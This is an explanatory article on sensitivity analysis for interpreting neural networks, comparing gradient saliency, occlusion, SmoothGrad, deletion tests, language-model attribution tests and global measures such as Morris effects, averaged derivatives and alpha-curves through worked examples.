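# Sensitivity analysis for explaining neural network outputs: local and global measures of input and weight influence

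## Measuring influence by changing a network's inputs or weights

Sensitivity analysis is the study of how a mathematical model's output changes when its inputs or internal settings change. A hydrologist with a computer model of a river basin might raise the rainfall by a tenth and measure how far the predicted flood peak moves. Researchers use the same procedure to explain the outputs of neural networks. A network that labels photographs contains millions of numbers, called weights, that nobody chose by hand, and a person learns very little from reading them one at a time. It is much easier to alter part of a photograph, run the network again and record how far the score for "dog" falls. The result is a relevance score, which measures how much that part of the photograph matters. Researchers can also change the weights and measure the effect on the output.

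Sensitivity analysis is older than deep learning. Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap Between Machine Learning and Sensitivity Analysis*, trace its roots to the statistical design of experiments and its emergence as a field to the 1970s and 1980s, when computing power became available. Researchers use it in hydrology, nuclear safety and economics, and the European Union requires it in policy assessment. Scholbeck and colleagues argue that interpreting machine-learning models is a form of sensitivity analysis, because every interpretation method works out how some output (a prediction, an error rate) responds to some input (a feature of the data, a training setting). This definition is wide enough to include almost any explanation method, though they don't claim that it includes all of them. It is harder to dispute their historical point that machine-learning researchers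 unknowingly rebuilt several of the older field's tools, including a way of splitting a function into simpler parts that goes back to 1948.

### The network and its outputs

A neural network is a function f(x; w), where x is the list of inputs and w is the list of weights. The inputs might be the brightness of each pixel in an image. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. The function is a chain of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and a constant called a bias (also part of w), and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

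Without that bend, the stacked layers would reduce to a single weighted sum, and each input's influence would be its coefficient, the same for every image. Because of the bend, an input can matter a great deal in one case and not at all in another, which causes most of the difficulty in the subject.

A network small enough to work out by hand has the same feature. Picture two circles on the left for the inputs x1 and x2, one circle in the middle for a hidden unit h (hidden because it is neither an input nor the output), and one circle on the right for the output. An arrow with weight -1 runs from each input to h, which has a bias of 1. Another arrow with weight -1 runs from h to the output, which also has a bias of 1. In symbols:

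h = ReLU(b + w1 x1 + w2 x2), with w1 = w2 = -1 and b = 1

f = c + v h, with c = 1 and v = -1

Combining the two lines gives f(x1, x2) = 1 - ReLU(1 - x1 - x2). For inputs between 0 and 1, this equals min(1, x1 + x2), so the network adds its two inputs and caps the total at 1.

At the input A = (0.9, 0.05), the hidden unit receives 1 - 0.9 - 0.05 = 0.05, the ReLU passes this on unchanged, and the output is 1 - 0.05 = 0.95. At B = (1, 1), the hidden unit receives 1 - 1 - 1 = -1, the ReLU turns this into 0, and the output is 1. The outputs are close, but the hidden unit is active only at A.

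This network has a single output. A classifier has one for each class, and its last layer produces raw scores called logits, z_1 to z_n, which can have any size and either sign. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

y_c = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_1) + ... + exp(z_n))

Logits of 2 for "dog" and 1 for "cat" give probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27. The probabilities depend only on the gap between the logits, so logits of 5 and 4 give the same result. During training, a loss function measures how wrong the network is. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. In this example, the loss is 0.31 if the picture shows a dog and 1.31 if it shows a cat.

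### The gradient and backpropagation

The partial derivative of the output with respect to one input or weight is the rate at which the output changes when that number changes by a tiny amount and everything else stays fixed. The gradient is the list of all these derivatives. Backpropagation computes them all with one forward pass and one backward pass. Estimating the input derivatives by changing each input in turn would take 120,001 runs of the network for a colour photograph of 200 by 200 pixels, which has 120,000 input numbers.

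Backpropagation relies on the chain rule. The forward run computes and stores the value of every unit. The backward pass starts with the derivative of the output with respect to itself, which is 1, and moves back towards the inputs, multiplying by the derivative of each step. In the small network, the step from the output to h multiplies by v. The step back through the ReLU multiplies by 1 if the unit's total was positive and by 0 if it was negative. The step to the input x1 multiplies by w1, while the step to the weight w1 multiplies by x1. The same pass therefore gives the derivatives for both inputs and weights. If a value affects the output by several routes, its derivative is the sum of the products along those routes.

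According to *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), a full gradient often takes four to five times as much computation as evaluating the function once. A theorem of Baur and Strassen, which *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) calls "one of the pillars of modern machine learning", shows that the gradient takes at most a constant multiple of the computation needed for the function, however many inputs there are. However, the memory needed for stored values can grow in proportion to the number of operations in the function, as *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) points out.

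### Five choices

An analyst has decisions to make before any relevance score appears. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, took 26 existing explanation methods that work by removing inputs and found that three choices were enough to specify each one: how it removes an input, which aspect of the model's behaviour it tracks, and how it condenses the results. By recombining these they produced more than 60 new methods. Once tiny nudges and changes to weights come in alongside removals, the list grows to five:

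- which output to watch (a logit, a probability, the loss);
- which factors to change (pixels, patches of pixels, words, weights);
- how far to change them (a tiny nudge, or replacement by some other value);
- over which cases (one input, or many drawn from a stated distribution);
- how to summarise the changes (with their signs, as absolute values, squared and averaged, or as shares of the output's variance, which are known as Sobol indices).

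In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) drew saliency maps, which show the pixels in a photograph that most affect the score of a class. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, examined a network that finds flooded land in satellite radar images. *Parameter-Level Attribution of Symmetry in Trained Networks Through Parameter-Wise Functional Sensitivity* (2026) scores the weights without changing the inputs.

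| Choice | Saliency map | Flood study | Weight scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | logit of one class | probability of a class, such as water, over a chosen area | the network's whole output |
| Factors | every pixel | patches of pixels | every weight and bias |
| Size of change | infinitesimal | replacement of the whole patch | infinitesimal |
| Cases | one photograph | one radar image | inputs drawn from a chosen distribution |
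| Summary | largest absolute derivative among a pixel's colour channels | average fall in probability, with its sign | root mean square of the derivative |

### How the choices alter the scores

The choice of output can reverse a conclusion. Simonyan and colleagues preferred logits because they wanted only the class in question to count. In a companion experiment, they generated artificial images to suit a given class and noticed that the class's probability can rise simply because the scores of the other classes fall.

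Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, generally favour taking gradients of the probabilities rather than the logits. Suppose that brightening one pixel raises every logit at the same rate K. The derivative of the "dog" logit is then K, which may be very large, but the probability of "dog" does not change, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The pixel therefore appears highly relevant when judged by the logit's gradient and irrelevant when judged by the probability's. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) gives a more general version, in which adding the same function of the input to all the logits can change their gradients arbitrarily without changing the loss.

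The gradient of a probability nearly vanishes where the network is most confident. The derivative of a class's probability y_c with respect to its own logit is y_c(1 - y_c), which is 0.25 when the probability is 0.5 but about 0.001 when it is 0.999. Lerma and Lucas therefore make an exception for methods that suffer from vanishing gradients. It is probably best to choose according to purpose, using the logit to find what contributes to the "dog" score alone and the probability to find what favours "dog" over other classes.

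How the input is changed matters at least as much. Schlegel and Hänsch kept the same network and radar images and varied only the size of the patches they replaced, from 8 to 128 pixels across, and the replacement values. Smaller patches produced smaller scores because they alter less of the image. In scenes with wide rivers, filling each patch with the average value of the background made water count in favour of the network's "water" prediction and land count against it. Filling each patch with the lowest value in the image channel made both count mostly in favour, with land generally counting more than water. Water looks dark in radar images, so filling a patch of land with a very dark value replaces it with something that resembles water. When Schlegel and Hänsch instead shuffled the pixels inside each patch, the shoreline stood out.

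Rankings can also change with the range of cases considered. *Learning Topological Features of Ẑ-invariants* (2026), which applies networks to a problem in topology, warns that the features that produce the steepest immediate change in the output often differ from those that correct classification depends on.

Such disagreement is common. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks by Krishna and colleagues. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Sarpong and Commey find much of this disagreement unsurprising because the methods compute different quantities. They propose a ten-item checklist on which authors state, among other things, which output they explained, what they counted as a feature and what they compared the input with.

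A checklist makes the choices visible but gives no reason to prefer one over another. Scholbeck and colleagues go further, complaining that concepts of interpretation in machine learning "are often determined by the interpretation method itself". There is no agreed true importance to check a score against, so importance comes to mean whatever a method measures. In fields that have used sensitivity analysis for longer, practitioners first decide what importance means for the task, such as finding the inputs that matter most or those that can safely be held constant, and then choose a suitable measure. The flood maps illustrate the problem, because no one can say whether the land in a radar image supports the prediction until someone decides what would be there in its place.

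### The deletion test

Researchers often use a deletion test to compare several sets of relevance scores. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) describe the procedure for images in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*. They rank the regions of an image by relevance score, overwrite the top-ranked region with random values, run the network again and record the output, then repeat with the next region. The better the ranking, the faster the output should fall. They average the drop over all the steps and over many images, and compare the result with that of a random ordering. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) treats word deletion and several other tests as variations on the same idea.

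Schlegel and Hänsch ran a version of the deletion test on their flood maps, measuring the overlap between predicted and actual water on a scale from 0 to 1. For the wide-river scenes, the overlap fell to about 0.3 within the first 30% of deletions when they used the ranking from background-average patches. With the ranking from lowest-value patches, it dropped steeply only after about 70%. This favours the background average, but the result can also depend on what replaces the deleted regions.

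## Sensitivity at a single input: gradients and occlusion

A deletion test needs a ranking of the inputs, and the cheapest way to produce one is to differentiate the network's output. The gradient score of an input x_i is the size of its partial derivative at the case in question, and some researchers square it:

R_i = |∂f/∂x_i|  or  R_i = (∂f/∂x_i)²

The two versions rank the inputs identically, so a deletion test gives both the same result. Squaring widens the gaps between scores (derivatives of 3 and 1 give scores of 9 and 1). Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) point out in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* that the squared scores add up to the squared length of the gradient. Each score is therefore a share of how steeply the output changes around x, not a share of the output itself.

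For a photograph, the analyst picks one output, usually a logit, and backpropagates from it to the pixels. Each pixel then has three derivatives, one for each colour channel. The analyst takes their absolute values or squares, keeps the largest or adds them up, and draws the result as a heat map with the same height and width as the photograph.

In the small network f = min(1, x1 + x2), the hidden unit is active at A = (0.9, 0.05), so the derivative for x1 is the product of the two weights on the path from x1 to the output, (-1) × (-1) = 1. The same holds for x2, so the gradient is (1, 1). At B = (1, 1) the hidden unit is inactive, so the gradient is (0, 0).

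### From discarding inputs to explaining predictions

In the 1990s, neural-network researchers measured the importance of inputs mainly to decide which to discard. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, call this pruning an "ensemble view" because it keeps or discards each input for the whole dataset. Work on expert systems came closer to explaining individual cases. In 1992 Suermondt used what is essentially occlusion, scoring a piece of evidence by how far a system's probabilities shifted without that evidence.

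Baehrens and colleagues proposed explaining a model's prediction for a single case by the gradient of the predicted probability at that case. Their main test was a classifier that predicts whether a chemical compound causes mutations in DNA from counts of 142 molecular substructures. The classifier was a Gaussian process, a smooth statistical model rather than a neural network, but the definition works for any model with a derivative. They ranked the substructures by their average derivative over 4,512 test compounds. Nine of the ten substructures that chemists knew to cause mutations ranked near the top. The tenth ranked 81st, apparently because very few compounds contained it. Five substructures known to suppress the effect had an average rank of 138 out of 142.

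An ensemble view could also have produced averages like these, but not the results for steroids. Substructures called epoxides usually make a compound mutagenic, but chemists had known since 1983 that steroids are an exception. Among compounds containing an epoxide, the derivative was positive for almost all the non-steroids and just below zero for almost all the steroids. The local scores therefore showed the exception, which an average over all compounds would have hidden.

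Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to deep image classifiers. They began with a linear model, in which a class's score is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of each weight measures the pixel's importance. A deep network is nonlinear, but near a given photograph its logit for a class is approximately a weighted sum of the pixels, with the gradient as the weights. A saliency map therefore shows which pixels need to change least to change the logit most.

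They also tried to locate objects with these maps, although the network had been trained without object locations. They took the top 5% of pixels as samples of the object and the bottom 30% as samples of the background, then used colour to fill in the rest, because a map may highlight only the most distinctive part of an object. In a 2013 competition, this method located objects with an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which had trained on marked locations. The maps did not cause all of the errors, since the network's five best guesses missed the correct label in 17.7% of validation images. The result is fair evidence that large gradients tend to fall on the object, but weaker evidence about individual pixels, because the colour step smooths over mistakes.

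### What is lost with the sign

In the chemists' example, signed scores put the substructures that cause mutations and those that suppress them at opposite ends of the ranking. Absolute values would give both groups high scores, so a chemist trying to make a drug safer would not know which to remove. Because absolute values discard the sign, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) left saliency maps out of their comparison of methods in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*.

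There is a decent argument for dropping the derivative's sign when the input is a photograph. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a ball. Brightening the pixels of a dark ball on a bright background lowers the "ball" score, so the derivatives are negative, while for a white ball on a dark background they are positive. The ball matters equally in both cases. Smilkov and colleagues got clearer pictures from absolute values on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. It makes sense to keep the sign for handwritten digits, which are always white on black in the dataset they used, because a positive derivative then indicates evidence for the class.

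### Finite changes and occlusion

Instead of differentiating, an analyst can change an input by a definite amount and run the network again. The simplest version is a numerical difference:

(f(x with ε added to x_i) - f(x)) / ε

As ε shrinks, this approaches the derivative. With larger steps, the result depends on the step's size and direction. At A, raising x1 by 0.01 raises the output by 0.01, a rate of 1. Raising x1 by 0.1 raises the output by only 0.05, to its maximum of 1, so the rate is 0.5. Lowering x1 by 0.1 gives a rate of 1 again.

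Miao and Matveev (2025), in *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, measured sensitivity in VGG-16, an older image classifier with five blocks of layers. They added a small ε to one colour channel of one pixel and recorded the change in the overall size of each block's output. In the first block, the maps of these changes differed visibly between red, green and blue. By the fourth block the three maps looked alike, which suggests that colour matters less in the deeper layers. The changes also shrank by a factor of about 100 from the first block to the last. Miao and Matveev admit that they could draw few firm conclusions from the maps. Their measure compares only the size of a block's output, so it would miss a change that rearranged the output without changing its size.

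Occlusion tests a much larger change to the input than a gradient does. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether a classifier was identifying the object in a photograph or only using its surroundings. They slid a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. If the square covered the face but left the ball visible, the top label became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature in the network's fifth layer responded to text on the bodywork, but the output was most sensitive to the wheel, so a strong response inside a network can be a poor guide to what the output depends on.

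Ancona and colleagues define a version that replaces one input at a time with zero:

R_i = f(x) - f(x with x_i = 0)

The gradient gives the derivative only at the input's actual value, while occlusion uses the average derivative between zero and that value. The occlusion score for x_i equals x_i multiplied by this average, with the other inputs held fixed. At A, the derivative for x1 is 1 all the way from 0 to 0.9, so the occlusion score is 0.9.

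### Cost and patch size

One backward pass gives the derivatives for every pixel, whereas occlusion needs a forward pass for each region it covers. The network that Zeiler and Fergus studied takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, so covering one pixel at a time would take 50,176 forward passes. Covering patches of 16 by 16 pixels instead reduces this to 196. Ancona and colleagues note that perturbation methods such as occlusion can take hours for a single image. But occlusion needs only the network's outputs, so it also works when a developer keeps the weights secret.

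Occluding patches saves time, but it also changes the result. When Ancona and colleagues covered the same photograph with grey squares of different sizes, the map concentrated on the main subject only with the larger squares. A small square hides a bit of fur or an ear, and the classifier can still recognize the animal from the rest, while a large square can hide everything that identifies it. Larger squares also lower the map's resolution, because each score applies to a whole patch and doesn't show which pixels in it mattered.

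The shape and filling of the patch are arbitrary too. Bau (2024), in *Salience Maps*, asks why the patch should be a square rather than a circle, and grey rather than a blurred copy of the image. Later researchers tried blurring and random masks, and found sensitive regions that were not square.

### Saturation and redundancy

The small network shows how the two kinds of score can disagree and how both can fail. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses the same network to make this point.

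| | A = (0.9, 0.05) | B = (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.95 | 1 |
| Gradient | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Fall in output when x1 becomes 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Fall in output when x2 becomes 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Fall in output when both become 0 | 0.95 | 1 |

At A, the two inputs are equally important by gradient, but x1 is eighteen times more important than x2 by occlusion. Both results are correct. Changing either input by the same small amount has the same effect on the output, but removing x1 has a far greater effect than removing x2 because x1 is much larger. An engineer worried about sensor noise would want the gradient, and someone asking which input's removal would change the output most would want occlusion.

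At B, removing both inputs changes the output from 1 to 0, but every score for a single input is zero. Anyone who looked only at the scores would wrongly conclude that the network ignores its inputs.

The two separate causes are saturation and redundancy. Saturation means that the output has reached its ceiling, so small changes in the input no longer affect it. Saturation alone makes the gradient miss an input's influence, but occlusion still detects it. For example, a network with one input and the output min(1, 2x) has a derivative of 0 at x = 1, but setting x to 0 lowers the output by 1. Redundancy means that either input is enough by itself. When x1 drops to 0 at B, x2 still keeps the output at 1. The derivative with respect to x1 is zero along the whole path from 1 to 0, and the change that occlusion measures is the integral of this derivative, so it is also zero.

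Redundancy is common in real inputs. A photograph may contain two dogs, and a film review may praise the film in three sentences. Covering one dog or deleting one of those sentences might barely change the prediction.

One remedy is to remove inputs in groups, but the number of possible groups grows very quickly. With 196 patches, there are 19,110 pairs and about 10^59 subsets. Larger patches help only when the redundant parts are next to each other. Second derivatives help in some cases. Baehrens and colleagues point out that the gradient can vanish at the very centre of a cluster of data, where the probability peaks, but the second derivatives still show along which direction it falls away. They also concede that second derivatives fail where the output is flat, as it is at B. Researchers developed integrated gradients and related methods partly for such cases.

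### Why gradient maps are noisy

Saliency maps of deep networks usually look speckled, with bright pixels scattered across the background. Smilkov and colleagues consider several explanations. The network's decision might really depend on these scattered pixels. The gradient might be a poor measure of importance. Or the derivatives might fluctuate so sharply between nearly identical images that their values at any single image mean little.

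Even in the small network, the gradient jumps sharply at the line where the hidden unit switches off. It is (1, 1) at (0.5, 0.49) and (0, 0) at (0.5, 0.51), although the output rises only from 0.99 to 1. A deep network has many hidden units, each with its own boundary, and a small change to a photograph can cross many of these boundaries.

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) showed in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* that this gets worse with depth. They built networks with one input, one output and 200 ReLU units in each hidden layer, gave them random weights, and plotted the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the plot looked like a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar derivatives. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

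This happens because only paths that run entirely through active units contribute to the derivative. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that any one input activates half the units in a layer and that two typical inputs have a quarter of the units active in common. Half of the units active for one input are therefore also active for the other, so each layer halves the fraction of active paths that the two inputs share. After L layers the correlation between the two gradients is 1/2^L, which is below 0.001 for ten layers.

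Skip connections, which add a layer's input directly to its output, slow the decline. In a residual network, which has these connections, the correlation falls in proportion to 1/√L, where L is the number of layers, if standard techniques keep the network's values at a steady scale. For 100 layers, the theory predicts a correlation between 0.1 and 0.7, depending on how strongly the network scales down what each layer adds.

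This explains well how depth makes gradients erratic, but it does not adequately explain saliency maps. The analysis covers networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the effect. Two photographs that look the same to a person probably activate far more than a quarter of the network's units in common. The theory also describes how a derivative varies from one input to another, whereas a speckled map shows how derivatives vary across the pixels of one image.

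Smilkov and colleagues have more direct evidence from a trained network. They gradually changed a photograph into a copy with noise too faint for a person to see, and tracked the derivatives for a single pixel. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives changed considerably, even compared with the largest derivative anywhere in the image.

### SmoothGrad

If single gradients are erratic, averaging many of them should help. SmoothGrad, the method that Smilkov and colleagues propose, makes n copies of the image, adds fresh random noise to each one, computes the gradient for each copy and takes the mean:

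M(x) = (1/n) × the sum of ∂f/∂x at (x + noise), over n copies

The noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Smilkov and colleagues found that a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and that using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. With 50 copies, the method takes about 50 times as much computation as a plain saliency map. They inspected a random sample of 200 images and judged SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than plain gradient maps. Adding noise to the training images also made the maps sharper, and combining this with SmoothGrad worked best.

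SmoothGrad smooths out jumps in the gradient near a boundary but doesn't help when the input is deep in a flat region. In the small network, with noise of σ = 0.1 on each input, x1 + x2 stays below 1 in about 64% of the noisy copies of A, so both inputs score 0.64. This is arguably more informative than the plain gradient of 1, because it reflects how close A is to the ceiling. At B, the noisy sum almost never falls below 1, so both scores remain at zero, and doubling the noise raises them only to 0.0002.

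Nobody knows for certain why the maps improve. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledge that the cause might be something other than fluctuating derivatives, such as noise affecting different textures differently. The best noise level also varies from image to image. Noise can also push a pixel below black or above white, outside the range of any real image. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes some of the noise that remains in the maps to these impossible samples and puts their share at up to 12.62%.

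The larger problem is that Smilkov and colleagues had no correct answer to compare the maps with, so they judged them by eye. A map can look convincing and still have little to do with what the network learned. Bau describes a well-known 2018 experiment in which Adebayo and colleagues ruined a network's ability to classify by scrambling the weights in its top layer. Some gradient-based methods still produced nearly the same maps.

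### Tests on language models

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each one into a list of numbers. Gradient methods differentiate the output with respect to those numbers and combine the results into one score per token. But a tiny change to the numbers does not correspond to any change in the text, and people who want to know whether a word mattered imagine deleting or replacing it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines agreement as the condition that relevance scores predict the effects of a stated set of changes to within a stated tolerance. It concludes that gradient methods fail this condition because the changes people have in mind are much larger than the ones a gradient describes.

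How badly they fail varies widely. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English datasets, using 500 examples from each. They kept the 20% of tokens with the highest scores, deleted the rest and measured how much of the original prediction survived. They repeated this with 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. The win rate is the percentage of random sets that the chosen tokens beat, so uninformative scores would average about 50%.

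Gradient scores had win rates from 29.5% for GPT-2 to 97.2% for Llama 3.1, both on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Gradients did worse than random in 14 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset. Attention scores, which measure how strongly the model's internal layers link one token to another, did worse than random in only 4. In the bad cases, gradient scores were highest for words such as "a" at the start of a sentence and low for words such as "gorgeous". Win rates also varied with the wording of the prompt. On the sentence task, three versions of the prompt gave GPT-2's gradient scores win rates of 14.7%, 24.0% and 68.6%.

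Basu and Chakraborty also replaced the unwanted tokens with tokens from other texts instead of deleting them. For Llama 3.2 on the sentence task, the win rate of attention scores fell from 86.4% to 42.6%, while that of gradient scores barely changed. A method can therefore pass or fail depending on how the test removes words. They recommend running at least two versions of the test and treating any difference between the results as uncertainty. Comparison with human judgement could not replace these tests, because the win rates had almost no correlation with how well the chosen tokens matched those that people had marked as important.

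Occlusion requires the same choice of replacement. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) averages over every token in the vocabulary instead of picking one replacement. A token's score is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the model's response given the full prompt and its average probability across the possible replacements. The average weights each replacement by its probability in that position, given the rest of the prompt. This is a more principled baseline than a blank, but the average has a term for every token in the vocabulary, which typically contains tens of thousands.

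In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found a flaw in an earlier kind of test, which keeps each token with a probability equal to its relevance score. A method that gives higher scores overall keeps more of the text and looks better for that reason alone. On film reviews, the test kept an average of 80 words with random scores, 21 with plain gradients, and 8 with Value Zeroing, a relative of occlusion that sets a token's internal representation to zero. Huang and Chan rescaled the scores so that every method kept the same expected share of the text, and repeated the test for shares from 5% to 95%.

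They ran the corrected test on Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion) over five datasets. When they kept the high-scoring words, plain gradients averaged 0.500 on one model and 0.467 on the other, where higher is better. Value Zeroing scored nearly the same, at 0.495 and 0.463, while random scores reached 0.427 and 0.365. When they removed the high-scoring words, both methods largely lost their advantage over random scores. Value Zeroing did slightly worse than random on one model, and plain gradients did slightly worse on the other.

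Even in the test that kept the high-scoring words, most methods beat random scores only when more than half of the text remained. Huang and Chan suggest that the models may need plenty of surrounding text to do the task at all, in which case even a perfect ranking would look poor when few words remain. Alternatively, the methods may be ranking the most important words in the wrong order.

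## Sensitivity across many inputs: averaged derivatives and variance shares

Relevance scores for one photograph or film review may not hold for the next. A bank that uses a neural network to predict which customers will default wants to know which inputs matter across all its customers, perhaps so that it can stop collecting the others. It needs a measure of global sensitivity, which summarises how the output changes over a distribution of inputs, such as the training data or a plausible range for each input. Some global scores average derivatives or finite changes over many cases, while Sobol indices divide the variance of the output among the inputs.

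### The Morris method

Morris (1991), in *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments*, wanted to find the important inputs of computer models that have many inputs and are too complicated to analyse mathematically. His method changes one input at a time, as occlusion does, but from many random starting points. It scales each input to run from 0 to 1, divides that range into p evenly spaced levels, and uses a step Δ that is a multiple of 1/(p - 1). The elementary effect of x_i at a point x is

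EE_i(x) = (f(x with Δ added to x_i) - f(x)) / Δ

An elementary effect is a numerical difference with a large step. To save runs, the analyst follows a random path through a grid of input values, changing one input at a time and keeping each change, until every input has moved once. With d inputs, a path takes d + 1 runs and gives one elementary effect per input. Analysts typically use 4 to 10 paths, so a model with 20 inputs needs 84 to 210 runs.

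Morris summarised each input's effects by their mean, μ, and standard deviation, σ. Later researchers added μ*, the mean of the absolute values. As Sadeghi and Matwin (2024) explain in *A Review of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods*, a large μ* indicates that the input strongly influences the output. A large σ indicates that the input acts nonlinearly or interacts with other inputs, so its effect depends on their values.

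The small network f = min(1, x1 + x2) has few enough grid points to list every effect. With four levels (0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1) and Δ = 2/3, the elementary effects of x1 are:

| | x2 = 0 | x2 = 1/3 | x2 = 2/3 | x2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 rises from 0 to 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| x1 rises from 1/3 to 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.43. The spread is large because, with the cap, raising x1 has its full effect when x2 is 0 and no effect when x2 is 1.

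In this network μ and μ* are equal, because increasing an input never lowers the output. In many other networks, increasing an input raises the output in some cases and lowers it in others, so the plain mean, μ, can badly understate that input's influence.

### Derivatives averaged over a dataset

Backpropagation gives a network's exact derivatives, so an analyst can average those instead of finite changes. Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2022), in *NeuralSens*, describe a package for the programming language R that computes the derivative for each input at every row of a dataset, usually the training data. It then reports the mean of these derivatives, their standard deviation, and their root mean square:

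RMS_i = √((1/N) × the sum of (∂f/∂x_i)² over N cases)

To demonstrate it, they trained a network with ten hidden units on artificial data. The target was X1² - 0.5 X2 plus a little noise, and a third input, X3, had no effect on it. All three inputs came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Input | Mean derivative | Standard deviation | Root mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
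| X1 | -0.005 | 1.945 | 1.945 |
| X2 | -0.486 | 0.067 | 0.490 |
| X3 | -0.003 | 0.030 | 0.030 |

The mean derivative makes X1 look as irrelevant as X3. The derivative of X1² is 2 X1, which is negative for half the data and positive for the other half, and these cancel. The root mean square of the derivative ranks X1 first, with a score about four times that of X2.

The same cancellation can occur in real data. Pizarroso and colleagues also trained a network to predict daily electricity demand in Madrid from the temperature and the type of day. The derivative for temperature was negative in winter, when a warmer day means less heating, and positive in summer, when it means more air conditioning. In an average over the whole year, the negative and positive values would offset each other and understate how much demand depends on temperature.

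Pizarroso and colleagues take a standard deviation near zero to mean that the input has a linear effect, though they admit that it is hard to say how close to zero it must be. A large standard deviation, like a large value of Morris's σ, can come from a nonlinear effect or from an interaction with another input. Pizarroso and colleagues interpret it only as a sign of nonlinearity, which is too narrow. For example, the function x1 × x2 is linear in x1 for any fixed x2, but its derivative with respect to x1 is x2, which varies from case to case.

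Derivatives also depend on units. Measuring temperature in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius divides the output's derivative with respect to temperature by 1.8, so analysts should put the inputs on a common scale before comparing their derivatives.

Pizarroso and colleagues tested whether the scores depend on a network's random starting weights by training 50 networks at each of three sizes (1, 10 and 20 hidden units). Once the networks had enough units to predict the target well, the scores barely varied. This is reassuring for a smooth function of three inputs, but good predictions do not guarantee stable derivatives, because a network's output can contain ripples too shallow to affect its accuracy yet steep enough to change its derivatives.

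The main advantage of averaged derivatives is speed. In *Sensitivity based Neural Networks Explanations*, Horel, Mison and colleagues (2018) used the root mean square of the derivatives to explain a network that predicts credit card defaults from 23 inputs. The calculation took 0.5 seconds for 25,000 customers, while LIME, which fits a simple linear model around each prediction, took 6 hours. The two methods agreed on four of the top five inputs. About 10 of the 23 inputs accounted for 90% of the total score. A smaller network trained on those inputs alone misclassified 18.47% of test customers, compared with 18.66% for the original network.

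### Inputs that matter in only a few cases

Squaring the derivatives prevents cancellation, but the average can still be small for an input with a strong effect on very few cases. Suppose one input has a derivative of 10 for one customer in a thousand and 0 for everyone else, while another has a derivative of 1 for every customer. The mean absolute derivatives are 0.01 and 1, and the root mean squares are 0.32 and 1. Both measures rank the second input higher, but discarding the first would greatly change the predictions for a few customers.

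Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues (2025), in *Metric tools for sensitivity analysis with applications to neural networks*, address this with alpha-curves. They generalise the root mean square by replacing the power 2 with any power α from 1 upwards:

M_α = ((1/N) × the sum of |∂f/∂x_i|^α over N cases)^(1/α)

M_α is the mean absolute derivative at α = 1 and the root mean square at α = 2. As α grows, the largest derivatives count for more, and M_α approaches the largest absolute derivative in the dataset. An alpha-curve plots M_α against α. It is flat if the derivative has the same size in every case and rises if the input matters more in some cases than in others. The curves for the two bank inputs cross at α = 3, and the curve for the rarely important input rises toward 10 while the other stays at 1.

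In the small network, with both inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the derivative with respect to each input is 1 in half the cases and 0 in the rest. M_α is therefore (1/2)^(1/α) for each input, which rises from 0.5 at α = 1 to 0.71 at α = 2 and 0.96 at α = 16.

The main demonstration uses 50,000 random cases of the function

Y = X1² + 2 X2 + (1/10) × the cube root of X3

X3 is almost irrelevant by the root mean square, but its alpha-curve climbs steeply after α = 4 and ends far above that of X2. This happens because the cube root is very steep near zero. Pizarroso and colleagues conclude that changing X3 near zero causes large changes in Y.

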